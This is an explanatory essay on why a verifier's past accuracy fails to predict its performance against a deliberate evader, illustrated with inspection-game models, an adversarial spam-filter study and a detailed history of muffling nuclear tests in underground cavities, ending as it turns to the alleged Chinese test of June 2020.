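# Why a verifier's accuracy on past cases does not predict its accuracy against a state that designs violations around it

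## What an accuracy record shows, and what it leaves out

Verification means checking whether a party keeps a rule it has accepted. An environmental agency does this when it samples the river below a factory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does it through safeguards, the inspections and accounting it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A spam filter does a simpler version of the same job. A verifier is any body, instrument or AI system that judges whether a party is keeping a rule, and an evader is a party that breaks the rule and tries to escape detection.

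People tend to trust a verifier because of its accuracy record, meaning how often it was right and wrong on cases whose truth is known. This is reasonable for a smoke detector, because fires don't adapt to avoid detection. But states study inspectors and can design violations to evade them, so a treaty partner may learn very little about the case that worries it from a record of cases that nobody designed to fool the verifier.

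*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) illustrates the problem with a plant whose manager saves money by letting waste run into the river, and an inspector who tests the water. To extend the example, suppose the inspector's kit has a detection threshold, the lowest concentration of a pollutant that it reliably picks up. Over the years a valve sticks, a night shift gets careless, and a manager empties a tank because he assumes nobody will look. These are natural cases, which nobody shaped to deceive the verifier. Then a new manager learns which kit the inspector carries and that she comes on weekday mornings. He discharges on Saturday nights, or dilutes the waste until every sample falls below the threshold. Either is a designed violation, one shaped by knowledge of the verifier in order to escape it. The inspector's kit works as well as before, but Saturday-night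 discharges are her blind spot, a kind of violation that a verifier misses or mistakes for something permitted.

A verifier's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases in which it reports a violation. Its miss rate is the share of real violations that it fails to report. Neither rate means much alone, since an inspector who never reports a violation has a false-alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%.

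Whether the false-alarm rate or the miss rate matters more depends on whether the verifier has just raised an alarm. If it has, and violations are rare, the alarm's reliability depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, worked through a screening test for a disorder that affects one newborn in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, a positive result is conclusive. If it gives one for every 13,000 healthy babies, a baby with a positive result has only a 4.9% chance of having the disorder. If the test also misses a tenth of the sick babies, that chance falls only slightly, to 4.5%. When the verifier raises no alarm, the miss rate matters more in judging how reassuring that result is.

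### How far 300 out of 300 goes

Suppose the inspected party is a state that has signed a treaty, and the verifier has caught 300 out of 300 natural violations. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all n violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to one in twenty when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 cases that is 1%, so a verifier that misses 1% of natural violations would still have a perfect record about one time in twenty.

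Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who claimed zero mortality in their series of operations to use it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, state that the rule requires the n trials to be independent. It also requires the next case to come from the same population as the first n. This condition is unstated, but it matters at least as much for verification. A surgeon can usually assume something close to it, because patients' anatomy is not designed to make the operation fail.

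A verifier's report of no violation is much weaker evidence of compliance if cheating states can design violations that it usually misses. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% belief that a state is cheating and, for simplicity, that the verifier never raises false alarms. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 cheat and 900 comply. If the verifier misses 1% of violations, it will report no violation for one cheating state and all 900 compliant ones, so such a report should lower the analyst's belief to 1 in 901, or about 0.1%. If the cheating states have designed their violations and the verifier misses 90% of such designs, it will report no violation for 90 cheating states and the same 900 compliant ones. The analyst's belief should then fall only to 90 in 990, or about 9%.

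If π is the prior belief and m is the miss rate, the belief after silence is πm / (πm + 1 − π). The verifier's past performance and its silence are the same in both calculations. Only m differs, and the 300 cases give a value of m for natural violations alone.

The 90% is a supposition, and an analyst will seldom know which sort of violation a cheating state would attempt. But it takes only a modest suspicion of design to spoil the reassuring figure:

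| Chance that a cheating state would design its violation | Overall miss rate | Belief in cheating after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 90% | 9.1% |

The answer in the second row is ten times the answer in the top row. The 300 cases provide no evidence about which row is right, because that depends on what the state wants, what it knows about the verifier and what resources it has.

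Testing the verifier on more natural violations does not show how well it would catch designed ones. If it goes on to catch all of 3,000 natural violations, the upper bound on its miss rate for them falls to 0.1%, and the probability that there is a natural violation when it reports none falls to about 0.01%. The corresponding probability for a designed violation stays at 9%, because the record contains no designed violations and the rule of three cannot give a bound without a sample.

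Repeated inspections of the same state also provide less evidence of compliance than one would hope. If each inspection had an independent 90% chance of missing a violation, 22 inspections that found nothing would lower the estimated probability of a violation to about 1%. But misses that share a cause are not independent. If a state dilutes its waste below the test kit's detection threshold, every inspection that uses a kit with that threshold will miss it.

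Winkler and colleagues warn against using an upper bound in further calculations as though it were the best estimate. In the newborn case, an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the false-alarm rate puts the baby's chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Their own estimate, which also uses what the doctors knew about the test, puts it at 5.3%, so the bound understates the danger. In the treaty example, the 1% bound overstates it. An analyst who starts with every miss rate equally likely and then sees 300 catches should expect a miss rate near 0.33%, which would leave the belief in cheating at about 0.04% instead of 0.1%. This correction is worth making, but it refines an estimate for natural violations and does not affect the 9%.

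### Three faults in the record

The evader chooses the case that the verifier must judge. In ordinary statistics the sampler worries about bad luck, and a large enough sample takes care of that. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the American research organisation RAND, worried instead that someone may tamper with the population from which the inspector draws, to lower the chance of detection. One of his examples was seismic events under a nuclear test ban, where the inspector can examine only some of the tremors and a tester may try to muffle an explosion so that it passes for something else. Rothenstein and Zamir make the same point in terms of hypothesis testing. The operator decides whether to act legally, and may do so with the inspector in mind, so legality is not a "state of nature" with a fixed frequency.

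This differs from the familiar problem of data going out of date. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) separates the two when discussing learning systems built to follow changing data. Those systems allow for data that change over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier itself. Ordinary drift may not affect a verifier's blind spots for years, whereas a state trying to evade detection looks for them.

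An accuracy record never counts undiscovered violations as misses. The verifier itself often established the truth of the 300 cases. If another 100 violations took place and nobody learned of them, the true miss rate is 25% (100 of 400), but the record still shows 300 out of 300. The record also counts the 100 hidden violations as states that the verifier correctly cleared. Iraq's undeclared nuclear work before 1991 is the standard example of a violation that can be hidden this way. The problem is smaller when the truth comes from a source other than the verifier, such as a defector, a later confession, an independent second instrument, or a trial in which the testers planted the violations. Anyone reading an accuracy record should therefore ask who decided what counted as a violation, and how they knew.

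The remaining problem is that a good verifier deters the easy violations and leaves the ones designed to evade it. Suppose 100 parties are inclined to cheat, 90 in the ordinary way and 10 with violations designed around the verifier, and the miss rates are those used above. If all 100 go ahead, about 10 violations escape, a miss rate of roughly 10%. If the verifier's reputation deters the 90, the other 10 still go ahead and 9 of them escape. The verifier has prevented 90 violations, but its miss rate on the attempts that still occur has risen from 10% to 90%. An analyst who keeps using the old rate will put too much trust in later findings of no violation.

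*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour, and *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) makes deterrence a central consideration in the design of verification. How serious the third fault is depends on the penalties for violation as well as on the verifier. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) examined the likelihood that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless he also fears consequences that outweigh his gains. Where penalties are weak, careless violations continue, and the record keeps filling with easy catches that make the verifier look better than it is.

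### Average case and worst case

An accuracy record measures average-case accuracy over a population of cases, with each kind of case weighted by how often it occurs. A treaty partner needs worst-case accuracy, which is the verifier's accuracy against whichever violation the evader would pick from those within its reach. This depends on the highest miss rate among those violations rather than the weighted average of the miss rates for all kinds.

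A verifier that misses only 1% of natural violations overall may still miss every violation of a particular kind, if that kind makes up no more than 1% of natural cases. Even a long trial may not reveal this weakness. If one natural violation in a thousand is of a kind the verifier cannot detect, a trial of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of that kind. A state that knows the verifier misses this kind of violation can use it every time.

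Inspection games, the branch of game theory that treats inspector and inspected as opponents, grew up around this gap. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, date its beginnings to the arms control and disarmament problems of the 1960s. The model in Rothenstein and Zamir shows how large the gap can be even for an instrument that never errs. The inspector may visit the plant once during the year, a complete check at the end of the year catches whatever remains, and the harm grows with the time between violation and detection. Set both error rates to zero. If violations began at random moments, as leaks do, the best date for the visit would be midyear, and the average violation would then run undetected for a quarter of the year. A manager who knows the date can start immediately after the visit and pollute for half the year. The inspector has missed nothing that was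 there to find on the day, and the harm has doubled. (By drawing the date at random, in the right proportions, she can hold the expected harm to about 37% of the year, a remedy that matters for the debate over how much a verifier should disclose.)

Machine learning researchers took up the problem later. Dalvi and colleagues, who knew of no earlier systematic treatment, modeled classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters the cases the classifier is meant to catch. They tested a standard spam filter of the period, which weighs each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail. Their data were 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages, about a fifth, when they were unaltered. When the researchers simulated a spammer who knew the filter's word weights and added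 up to 20 of the words most typical of legitimate mail to each message, the filter missed all 481.

They also built a filter that expected the spammer to add words. It missed 93 messages, so the damage was reversible, at least when the filter's designers knew the spammer's options and costs exactly. The researchers call such complete mutual knowledge unlikely in practice. When the simulated spammer could swap words for synonyms instead of adding them, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages, and the filter that anticipated the spammer still missed 164.

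Not every verifier is helpless against every evader. In the same model, the spammer alters a message only when the alteration costs less than a successful delivery is worth, and he will not change an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. "Worst case" therefore has to mean the worst evasion that a particular evader can find, has the resources to carry out, and would still want. A state with a large budget and years to prepare has more options than a spammer with 20 words.

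### What a record is still good for

One can still argue that accuracy records are indispensable, because a bad record is enough to rule a verifier out, even though a good one doesn't show that it will withstand an evader. An evader can always commit a natural violation, so the worst-case miss rate is at least as high as the rate for the natural violation that is easiest to miss, and therefore at least as high as the average. If a verifier misses 30% of natural violations, an evader doesn't need to be clever to defeat it. Records expose broken instruments and untrained inspectors, and they are probably enough to rule out most of the verifiers that deserve no trust.

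Records also measure false alarms, and the false-alarm rate applies much better to the adversarial case, because a party that keeps the rule has no reason to disguise what it does. Dalvi and colleagues assume this in their model, where the adversary can alter only the guilty messages. The ordinary filter wrongly blocked 2 of the 2,412 legitimate messages both before and after the attack. The assumption can fail, since a state might stage suspicious but innocent events to discredit an inspectorate. But it holds often enough to be useful, and the newborn example shows how important it is for an accuser to know the false-alarm rate before making a charge public.

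The strongest argument for accuracy records is that a verifier that reliably catches easy violations forces an evader to attempt harder ones. Much of the optimism in Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), a study of whether inspectors could police a broad disarmament agreement, rests on this. Melman estimated that devastating a large country would take 200 to 400 big missiles, each with 20,000 to 30,000 parts, and that producing them would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of labour. An evader would have to hide activity at many points at once, while the inspectors would need to succeed at only a few. Melman therefore wanted an inspection system to make evasion extremely difficult, and thought a guarantee of perfect compliance was neither possible nor necessary.

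The argument works well for missile fleets but weakens as the forbidden item gets smaller. Melman conceded that an evader might bypass the inspection points by turning to biological weapons instead of atomic ones, or by hiding existing arms before the inspectors arrived. The argument also includes no figure for the miss rate. An analyst can know that evasion has become harder and still not know whether a particular state has done it anyway.

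An accuracy record is a set of black-box tests, which cover only a verifier's inputs and outputs. Finding the verifier's worst case takes evidence about its internals as well, meaning the sensors, thresholds, schedules, procedures, code or model weights it uses to reach a judgement. An evader who knows the internals can design violations with far less trial and error, and so can a friendly tester playing the evader.

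In 1958, Melman gave three "Evasion Teams" the same instructions and had each independently plan how to defeat the inspection system that his own study proposed. They judged secret production of intricate weapons to be very difficult, which supported his estimate. Team B thought the method most likely to succeed was concealing arms while the inspection system was still coming into force, and Melman agreed. The teams included no military men or government officials and had worked for only a short time, and he regarded their plans as no more than an approximation of what full-time professionals had probably devised already. If a team finds a plan that works on paper, inspectors can try to fix the weakness it reveals, but a team's failure to find one sets no upper limit on the miss rate, because a better team might succeed.

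## Nuclear tests muffled in underground cavities

A nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity shakes the ground far less than the same explosion packed tightly in rock. Seismologists call this effect cavity decoupling, and using it to hide a test is probably the most thoroughly studied designed violation in arms control. It is also unusual because physics puts some limit on how much the evader can gain, and no record of past detections can establish such a limit.

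The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its main verifier is the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, plus sensors for sound waves and radioactive debris. The seismic network has an excellent accuracy record. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), a US National Academy of Sciences assessment of how well the treaty could be policed, notes that more than 60 stations detected India's test of 11 May 1998 and Pakistan's of 28 May. Both governments announced those tests, so they count as cases not designed to evade detection.

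### How a network tells an explosion from an earthquake

A station has to detect a signal before anyone can determine what caused it. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard detector, which compares the average ground motion over a short window with the average over a long one and flags an arrival when the ratio passes a set threshold. Once three or more stations have flagged waves from the same source, analysts can usefully estimate where and when the event happened. Identification, which means deciding whether the source was a nuclear explosion, is a separate step from detection and is usually harder.

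Analysts can tell explosions from earthquakes because the two move rock differently. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which efficiently produces P-waves, the fast compression waves that reach a station first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger S-waves, which shear the rock sideways and arrive later. Shallow earthquakes also produce stronger surface waves, typically six to eight times larger than those from an explosion that sends equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. Analysts can also rule out an explosion if they are confident that the source lies more than 10 kilometres down.

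These methods work less well on small events. Each unit of seismic magnitude represents a tenfold difference in the amplitude of ground motion, and below about magnitude 4, surface waves are usually too weak for distant stations to measure. Smaller earthquakes are also much more common, which leaves more events to rule out as tests. About 7,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, and about 60,000 reach magnitude 3. In December 1992 a tremor of about magnitude 2.5 occurred near Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, and seismologists needed several months to establish that it was an earthquake.

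One evasion proposal from around 1970 was to defeat the surface-wave comparison by firing a series of explosions whose combined waves would look like an earthquake's. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), which updated the 2002 assessment, lists this among the proposals unlikely to succeed. The method was designed to fool analysts who compared waves at only two periods, about 1 second and 20 seconds. It fails now that digital stations record a broad range of periods.

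Monitoring stations are also closer to test sites than they used to be. Before 1987 the United States monitored foreign tests mostly by seismic waves that had travelled more than 1,500 kilometres through the deep Earth. Regional waves, which stay in the crust and uppermost mantle, are typically stronger at stations within about 1,200 kilometres, but they are harder to interpret because they depend on local geology.

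The distant stations missed some explosions at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union is now known to have carried out 340 underground tests there between 1961 and 1989, and Western seismologists documented most of them at the time. Regional recordings from Central Asia became available after the Soviet Union broke up, and seismologists used them to find 26 more explosions, most of them smaller than a kiloton (the energy of about 1,000 tons of TNT). Until then, no Western accuracy record could have included those 26 misses.

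### What a cavity does to the signal

In an ordinary underground test, rock or packed material surrounds the device, and seismologists call the explosion tamped. Much of the energy melts, crushes and permanently deforms the nearby rock, and strong seismic waves spread out from the damaged zone. In a large enough air-filled cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas. The pressure on the wall can then stay within the rock's elastic limit, so the rock springs back afterwards and sends out much weaker waves.

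The decoupling factor is the amplitude of the waves from a tamped explosion divided by the amplitude from a muffled one of the same yield. An explosion is fully decoupled when it does not stress the surrounding rock beyond its elastic limit. It still sends out some waves, and enlarging the cavity would not weaken them further.

Leith (2001), in *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, credits the idea of cavity decoupling to the physicist Albert Latter, who developed it in 1959. The United States presented it to the Soviet Union and Britain at the test-ban talks, explaining to the Soviets how they might cheat, or at least why American negotiators worried that they could. It has been one of the main technical objections to a complete test ban ever since.

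Early theoretical estimates put the decoupling factor as high as 200 or more. The first American measurements came from Cowboy, a series of chemical explosions in salt in 1959. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, the initial estimates from Cowboy ranged from 100 to 150. Analysts later realised that conventional explosives are much less efficient in a large cavity than when tamped, so part of the apparent muffling had come from the explosive rather than the cavity. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to about 70.

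Soviet scientists ran a similar series in Kirghizia in 1960, with 10 tamped and 12 muffled chemical explosions of up to 6 tons in limestone. Western researchers could study the results in detail only in the 1990s. Murphy, Kitov and colleagues compared a muffled one-ton explosion with a tamped one and found that the cavity reduced peak ground displacement by a factor of about ten (*Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities*, 1996). Chemical explosions have more often given factors of 10 to 30 than 70, so the factor of 70 is closer to an evader's best case than to the likely result.

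Reducing the seismic amplitude by a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85 units, because magnitude rises by one for each tenfold increase in amplitude. Amplitude is roughly proportional to yield, so a fully muffled explosion of 1 kiloton looks like a tamped one of 1,000/70 tons, or about 15 tons, and a muffled 10-kiloton explosion looks like a tamped one of about 150 tons.

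People have often taken this conversion too far. According to the National Research Council, nobody can fully decouple a 70-kiloton test, and the monitoring system would detect with confidence a signal the size of a tamped 1-kiloton test. The Council therefore rejects both parts of the claim that a 70-kiloton test could be made to look like a 1-kiloton test and so escape detection.

### Sterling and Azgir

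Only two nuclear explosions provide a usable measurement of how much a cavity muffles the seismic signal. The first was Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton explosion that the United States set off on 3 December 1966 in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. It took place in the cavity left by Salmon, a tamped explosion of 5.3 kilotons on 22 October 1964. A computer calculation shortly before Sterling gave a decoupling factor of about 125, but the observed factor was about 72, plus or minus 8. The cavity muffled the explosion very well, but the signal was about 1.7 times as strong as calculated.

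The second measurement came from Azgir, in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union set off a tamped explosion of 64 kilotons on 22 December 1971. On 29 March 1976 it set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in the resulting cavity. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* (1993) treats the two pairs of explosions as counterparts, but they differ because the Azgir cavity was large enough to fully decouple only about 3 kilotons, so the 1976 explosion was only partially decoupled.

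The two Azgir explosions had magnitudes of 6.06 and 4.06, so the first explosion's waves were 100 times larger. Its yield was only 6.4 to 8 times larger. If amplitude is proportional to yield, the cavity reduced the second explosion's waves by a factor of roughly 12 to 16. The seismologist Lynn Sykes's published figure is 12 to 15. At a distant station, the muffled explosion's waves were as large as those from a tamped explosion of about 640 tons.

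More recent computer codes did not reproduce this result, even though their designers had adjusted them to match Sterling. They gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, so an evader who had relied on them would have produced a signal three to five times as strong as he expected. The table converts each estimate and measurement into magnitude and apparent yield.

| Source of the figure | Decoupling factor | Loss of magnitude | What 1 kiloton would look like at that factor |
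|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, first reading | 100–150 | 2.0–2.2 | 7–10 tons |
| Cowboy, corrected | about 70 | 1.85 | 14 tons |
| Sterling, calculated beforehand | about 125 | 2.1 | 8 tons |
| Sterling, observed | about 72 | 1.86 | 14 tons |
| Azgir, later codes | 50–65 | 1.7–1.8 | 15–20 tons |
| Azgir, observed | 12–15 | 1.1–1.2 | 67–83 tons |

In all three cases, the first reading or the calculation overstated how effective muffling was. The National Research Council suggests that the computer codes were wrong because salt around a real cavity behaves differently from the samples used to measure its properties, especially after a nuclear shock.

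The Azgir result shows how quickly the benefit of decoupling disappears when an explosion is too large for its cavity. It does not show that full decoupling fails at 10 kilotons, because nobody tried that. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1988 that muffling changes so steeply with cavity size that the outcome of partial decoupling is hard to predict. In an unfavourable case, the signal could even be stronger than that of a tamped explosion.

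Sources also disagree about whether anyone outside the Soviet Union noticed the 1976 test. Kitov writes that decoupling hid the explosion from seismic observations outside the country. But the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council both state that stations as far away as Canada detected it, and that news reports promptly identified it as a muffled nuclear test.

The evidence for detection is much better. Kitov makes his claim in a single sentence and gives no station data. The National Research Council gives a magnitude and reports that many stations in Europe and Asia recorded the explosion well, citing Sykes's 1996 analysis. *Underground nuclear explosions at Azgir, Kazakhstan* recomputes magnitudes for 17 nuclear explosions at the site, with yields from about 0.01 to 100 kilotons. Stations abroad can easily detect a magnitude of about 4. The claim of prompt identification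 is weaker, because it rests on news reports that neither American assessment names. It is therefore safer to treat Azgir as a test that foreign stations certainly detected and foreign analysts probably identified.

### Why high frequencies help the monitors

The factor of 70 applies only to low-frequency waves. Any explosion produces waves over a range of frequencies, and their strength is nearly constant up to a point called the corner frequency, then falls above it. The corner frequency depends largely on the size of the region that generates the waves, and is lower for a larger region. A tamped explosion damages rock over a wide zone, while a muffled explosion generates waves from a smaller region. For 10 kilotons, the calculated corner frequency is 2 hertz (cycles per second) for a tamped explosion and 12.5 hertz for a muffled one.

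Between those two frequencies, the tamped signal weakens as frequency rises but the muffled signal does not, so the ratio between them, the decoupling factor, shrinks. In the calculation for 10 kilotons, it drops from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 hertz. For 1 kiloton, the decline happens at higher frequencies, with a factor of 30 at about 15 hertz and 10 at about 25 hertz. A rule of thumb in the Office of Technology Assessment study is that the high-frequency factor is roughly the cube root of the low-frequency one, so a factor of 70 would fall to about 4.

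Waves that have crossed the deep Earth usually reach a station at frequencies of about 3 hertz or less, where the evader gets nearly the full benefit of the cavity. Regional waves, which nearby stations record, can carry frequencies of up to 20 hertz. The muffled explosion is no stronger at 10 hertz than at 1, but these stations can use an extra band of frequencies where the explosion's signal has not yet fallen away. The gain depends on how well the local crust carries high-frequency waves. The National Research Council judged that the crust carries them well in most of Russia, in all of North Korea and near the Chinese and Indian test sites.

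The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. From the Salmon and Sterling recordings, the Office of Technology Assessment derived a muffling factor of about 7 at 20 hertz for a 1-kiloton explosion, a larger drop than the calculations above imply. It warned that the instruments at Salmon could not provide reliable data above 20 hertz.

For about two decades, analysts also misjudged the frequencies in Sterling's signal. The original analysis put its corner frequency near 10 hertz, a quarter of what the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* (1987) re-examined the recordings and found that the original analysis had not properly accounted for noise. With that corrected, Sterling agreed almost perfectly with the theory. The error had made muffled explosions seem weaker at high frequencies than they are, so correcting it favoured the monitors. An evader who had relied on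 the original result would have underestimated what a nearby station could detect.

Monitors have improved their methods as well as their instruments. In threshold monitoring, which the Norwegian research organisation NORSAR pioneered, analysts combine recordings from several stations, using time delays suited to one location, to calculate the largest event that could have gone undetected there at each moment. For Novaya Zemlya, this limit was below magnitude 2.5 most of the time and on some days close to 2, which corresponds to less than 10 tons of tamped explosive. With a muffling factor of 70, even a fully muffled explosion there on a quiet day would probably have had to be smaller than 700 tons to stay hidden.

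A finding of no explosion offers a different kind of assurance from an accuracy record, because it comes with a limit on the size of explosion the network could have missed. The limit allows for an evader who muffles as well as anyone is known to have done, but it depends on the assumption that muffling cannot reduce the seismic signal by more than a factor of 70. The corrected Cowboy data support that assumption, as does a 1990 re-examination of Salmon and Sterling, which concluded that a larger cavity would not have produced a factor much above 70. If some other arrangement could achieve a factor of 140, the limit would double to 1.4 kilotons.

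Waveform cross-correlation can also find signals too weak for the standard detector, by searching new recordings for signals that resemble those of a known earlier event at nearly the same place. Kitov, who used it to re-examine the day in June 2020 on which American officials allege that China tested a weapon, estimates that it lowers the detection threshold by about a factor of ten. The method still depends on past cases, because it needs an earlier event nearby as a template. In quiet regions without templates, monitors rely more on threshold monitoring and on the suspicion that any tremor there would arouse.

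### How large a muffled test could be

Expert opinion has changed over the years, mostly because monitoring has changed. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a network could monitor explosions above about 10 kilotons with high confidence, whatever the evader tried. It thought decoupling was possible below 1 or 2 kilotons, and it found no convincing evidence that analysts could reliably identify such tests with the technology of the day. The range in between was debatable.

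The National Academy of Sciences examined the same range in 2002. By then the treaty's primary network could detect tamped explosions of 100 tons or less, so a cavity that reduced the signal by a factor of 70 could in principle hide a test of up to 7 kilotons. The Academy considered that upper limit implausible because an evader would have to overcome many obstacles besides the seismometers. It concluded that nobody could reliably hide a muffled test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons.

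Ten years later the National Research Council's seismology subcommittee went further. It judged that tests of 1 to 10 kilotons muffled by factors of 50 to 100 were "not credible" for countries of special concern to the United States, and that existing monitoring would probably detect them. It based this partly on the two Azgir explosions, from which it estimated that a fully muffled test there would have a magnitude of 2.4 at 1 kiloton and 3.4 at 10 kilotons. The 2002 assessment had put the primary network's threshold for most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa at a magnitude of about 3.0 to 3.25, or 30 to 60 tons. At that threshold, the network would detect the fully muffled 10-kiloton test. It would miss the 1-kiloton test unless it was more sensitive in that area or other stations helped.

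Thousands of seismometers around the world monitor earthquakes for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The subcommittee reported that the treaty's own network could detect a 15-ton explosion at Novaya Zemlya, and that seismologists had detected chemical explosions of one or two tons from about 300 kilometres away in northeast China. But detecting a signal this small may not be enough to identify its source. For distant stations, the identification threshold is roughly half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold, so identification requires a signal about three times as strong. At regional distances, the two thresholds appear to be much closer.

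The subcommittee's other argument was that an evader must meet several conditions at once. The muffling has to work, no radioactive gas can escape, satellites must detect nothing suspicious and everyone involved has to keep quiet. The evader may also have to repeat all this, because developing a weapon can take a series of tests. As an invented example, if there were five such conditions and each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%. The conditions are not independent, since a state that is good at meeting one is likely to be good at meeting others. That would raise the figure, but never above the chance of the least likely condition.

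Turnbull, one of three researchers associated with a more worried view, argued in papers of 1995 and 2002 that explosions much larger than 1 kiloton could feasibly be muffled. He claimed that the Soviet Union had already tested evasively in mines in 1972 and 1979. The subcommittee replied that stations had recorded both explosions. At least 47 stations detected the first, which had a yield of 2.1 kilotons and a magnitude of 4.6, so it was plainly not muffled. The second had a yield of about 0.3 kilotons, and a Norwegian seismic array recorded it at magnitude 3.3.

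This reply refutes the claim about 1972 but is less conclusive about 1979. *The New York Times* reported the 1979 explosion in 1992, and the seismological analysis that the subcommittee cites is from 1993. The analysis shows that the explosion left a clear trace, but not that an analyst without the newspaper's information would have recognised it as a nuclear explosion among the thousands of other traces from that year.

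Leith, of the US Geological Survey, put the greatest uncertainty between 1 and 10 kilotons. He accepted that monitoring had improved but argued that underground engineering had too, so nobody could assume that monitoring was improving faster. He also pointed out that both superpowers had already contained muffled explosions of up to about 10 kilotons, although foreign stations detected the largest, Azgir. The National Research Council's main committee later found no new technical developments that would make evasion easier, and little new information about decoupling since 2002. Its greater confidence came from better monitoring.

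Murphy and colleagues called cavity decoupling the greatest challenge to seismic monitoring of a test ban because the Sterling test had proved the concept and little else was known about it. The experimental data were too few and uncertain to settle the important questions, and the computer models depended on poorly known properties of rock. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about both the subcommittee's conclusion and the evader's prospects. Murphy later acknowledged that his models did not fit explosions too large for their cavities, which removes some of the support for muffling at higher yields.

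On balance, the subcommittee has the better case for the upper part of the range, where the network can detect even a perfectly muffled test. Near 1 kiloton, its conclusion depends more on the obstacles other than seismic detection and on which country is trying. The qualification "countries of concern" matters because the 2002 assessment had judged Russia and China best placed to succeed, given their long testing experience. The subcommittee also had in mind an evader who wants a high probability of escaping detection. A state willing to accept an even chance of exposure would have an easier task.

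### The evader's own lack of a record

A state planning to hide a nuclear test in a cavity has hardly any evidence from past tests of how well the cavity would muffle it. The only nearly fully decoupled nuclear explosion on record is Sterling, at 0.38 kilotons. Azgir was larger but only partially decoupled. The evidence from a third test, the American Mill Yard test of 1985, is uncertain. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment counted it as another measurement of a decoupling factor of 70, while noting that the tamped explosion used for comparison was 100 times larger and took place elsewhere. By 2012 the National Research Council regarded the amount of decoupling at Mill Yard as unknown.

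The calculation that limits trust in a verifier with 300 catches limits an evader's trust in a method with one success much more. By the same one-in-twenty standard, a method that has worked once could still fail 95% of the time. The evader also has evidence from theory and chemical experiments, but the theoretical predictions for both Sterling and Azgir were wrong, and it is uncertain how results from chemical explosives carry over to nuclear ones. The United States is still running chemical experiments on the problem in Nevada, and Los Alamos National Laboratory lists two more for 2026 and 2027.

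A cautious state would have to leave a large margin, because the device might exceed its planned yield and turn full decoupling into partial decoupling. There is no practical experience of muffling a nuclear explosion in hard rock, and the National Research Council thought that a state trying to avoid detection there should count on reducing the seismic signal by a factor of no more than 10 to 20. A 1-kiloton explosion would then produce the signal of an unmuffled explosion of 50 to 100 tons, which is around or above the primary network's detection threshold across most of Eurasia.

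The evader's uncertainty deters only a state that fears being caught, and the verifier still doesn't know what share of muffled tests it would miss. All the known examples are American or Soviet, but the record would look the same whether no other state had tried or one had tried and gone undetected.

Rehearsal, the normal way to remove such doubts, is nearly useless here. Unlike a spammer, who can send trial messages to his own account until one gets through, a state can only find out whether its muffling works at 2 kilotons by setting off a 2-kiloton explosion, which carries the same risk of exposure as the test itself. Even if no one reported the trial, the state could not be sure it had escaped detection, because a foreign government might keep its detection secret and because the recordings survive. The 26 explosions at Semipalatinsk came to light only when seismologists gained access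 to old regional data, and cross-correlation now lets analysts search stored recordings for signals that earlier methods missed.

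## The alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

In February 2026, American officials accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 in an underground cavity, to muffle it so that other countries would not recognise it. This would be the first publicly known use of muffling to break the test ban. If the officials are wrong, they probably mistook a small earthquake or an ordinary blast for a nuclear test.

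### What the instruments recorded

Nobody has publicly disputed the seismic recording. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs the International Monitoring System, reported in a statement of 17 February 2026 that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC (CTBTO, 2026). The Makanchi station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur nuclear test site (Reuters, 2026), recorded them.

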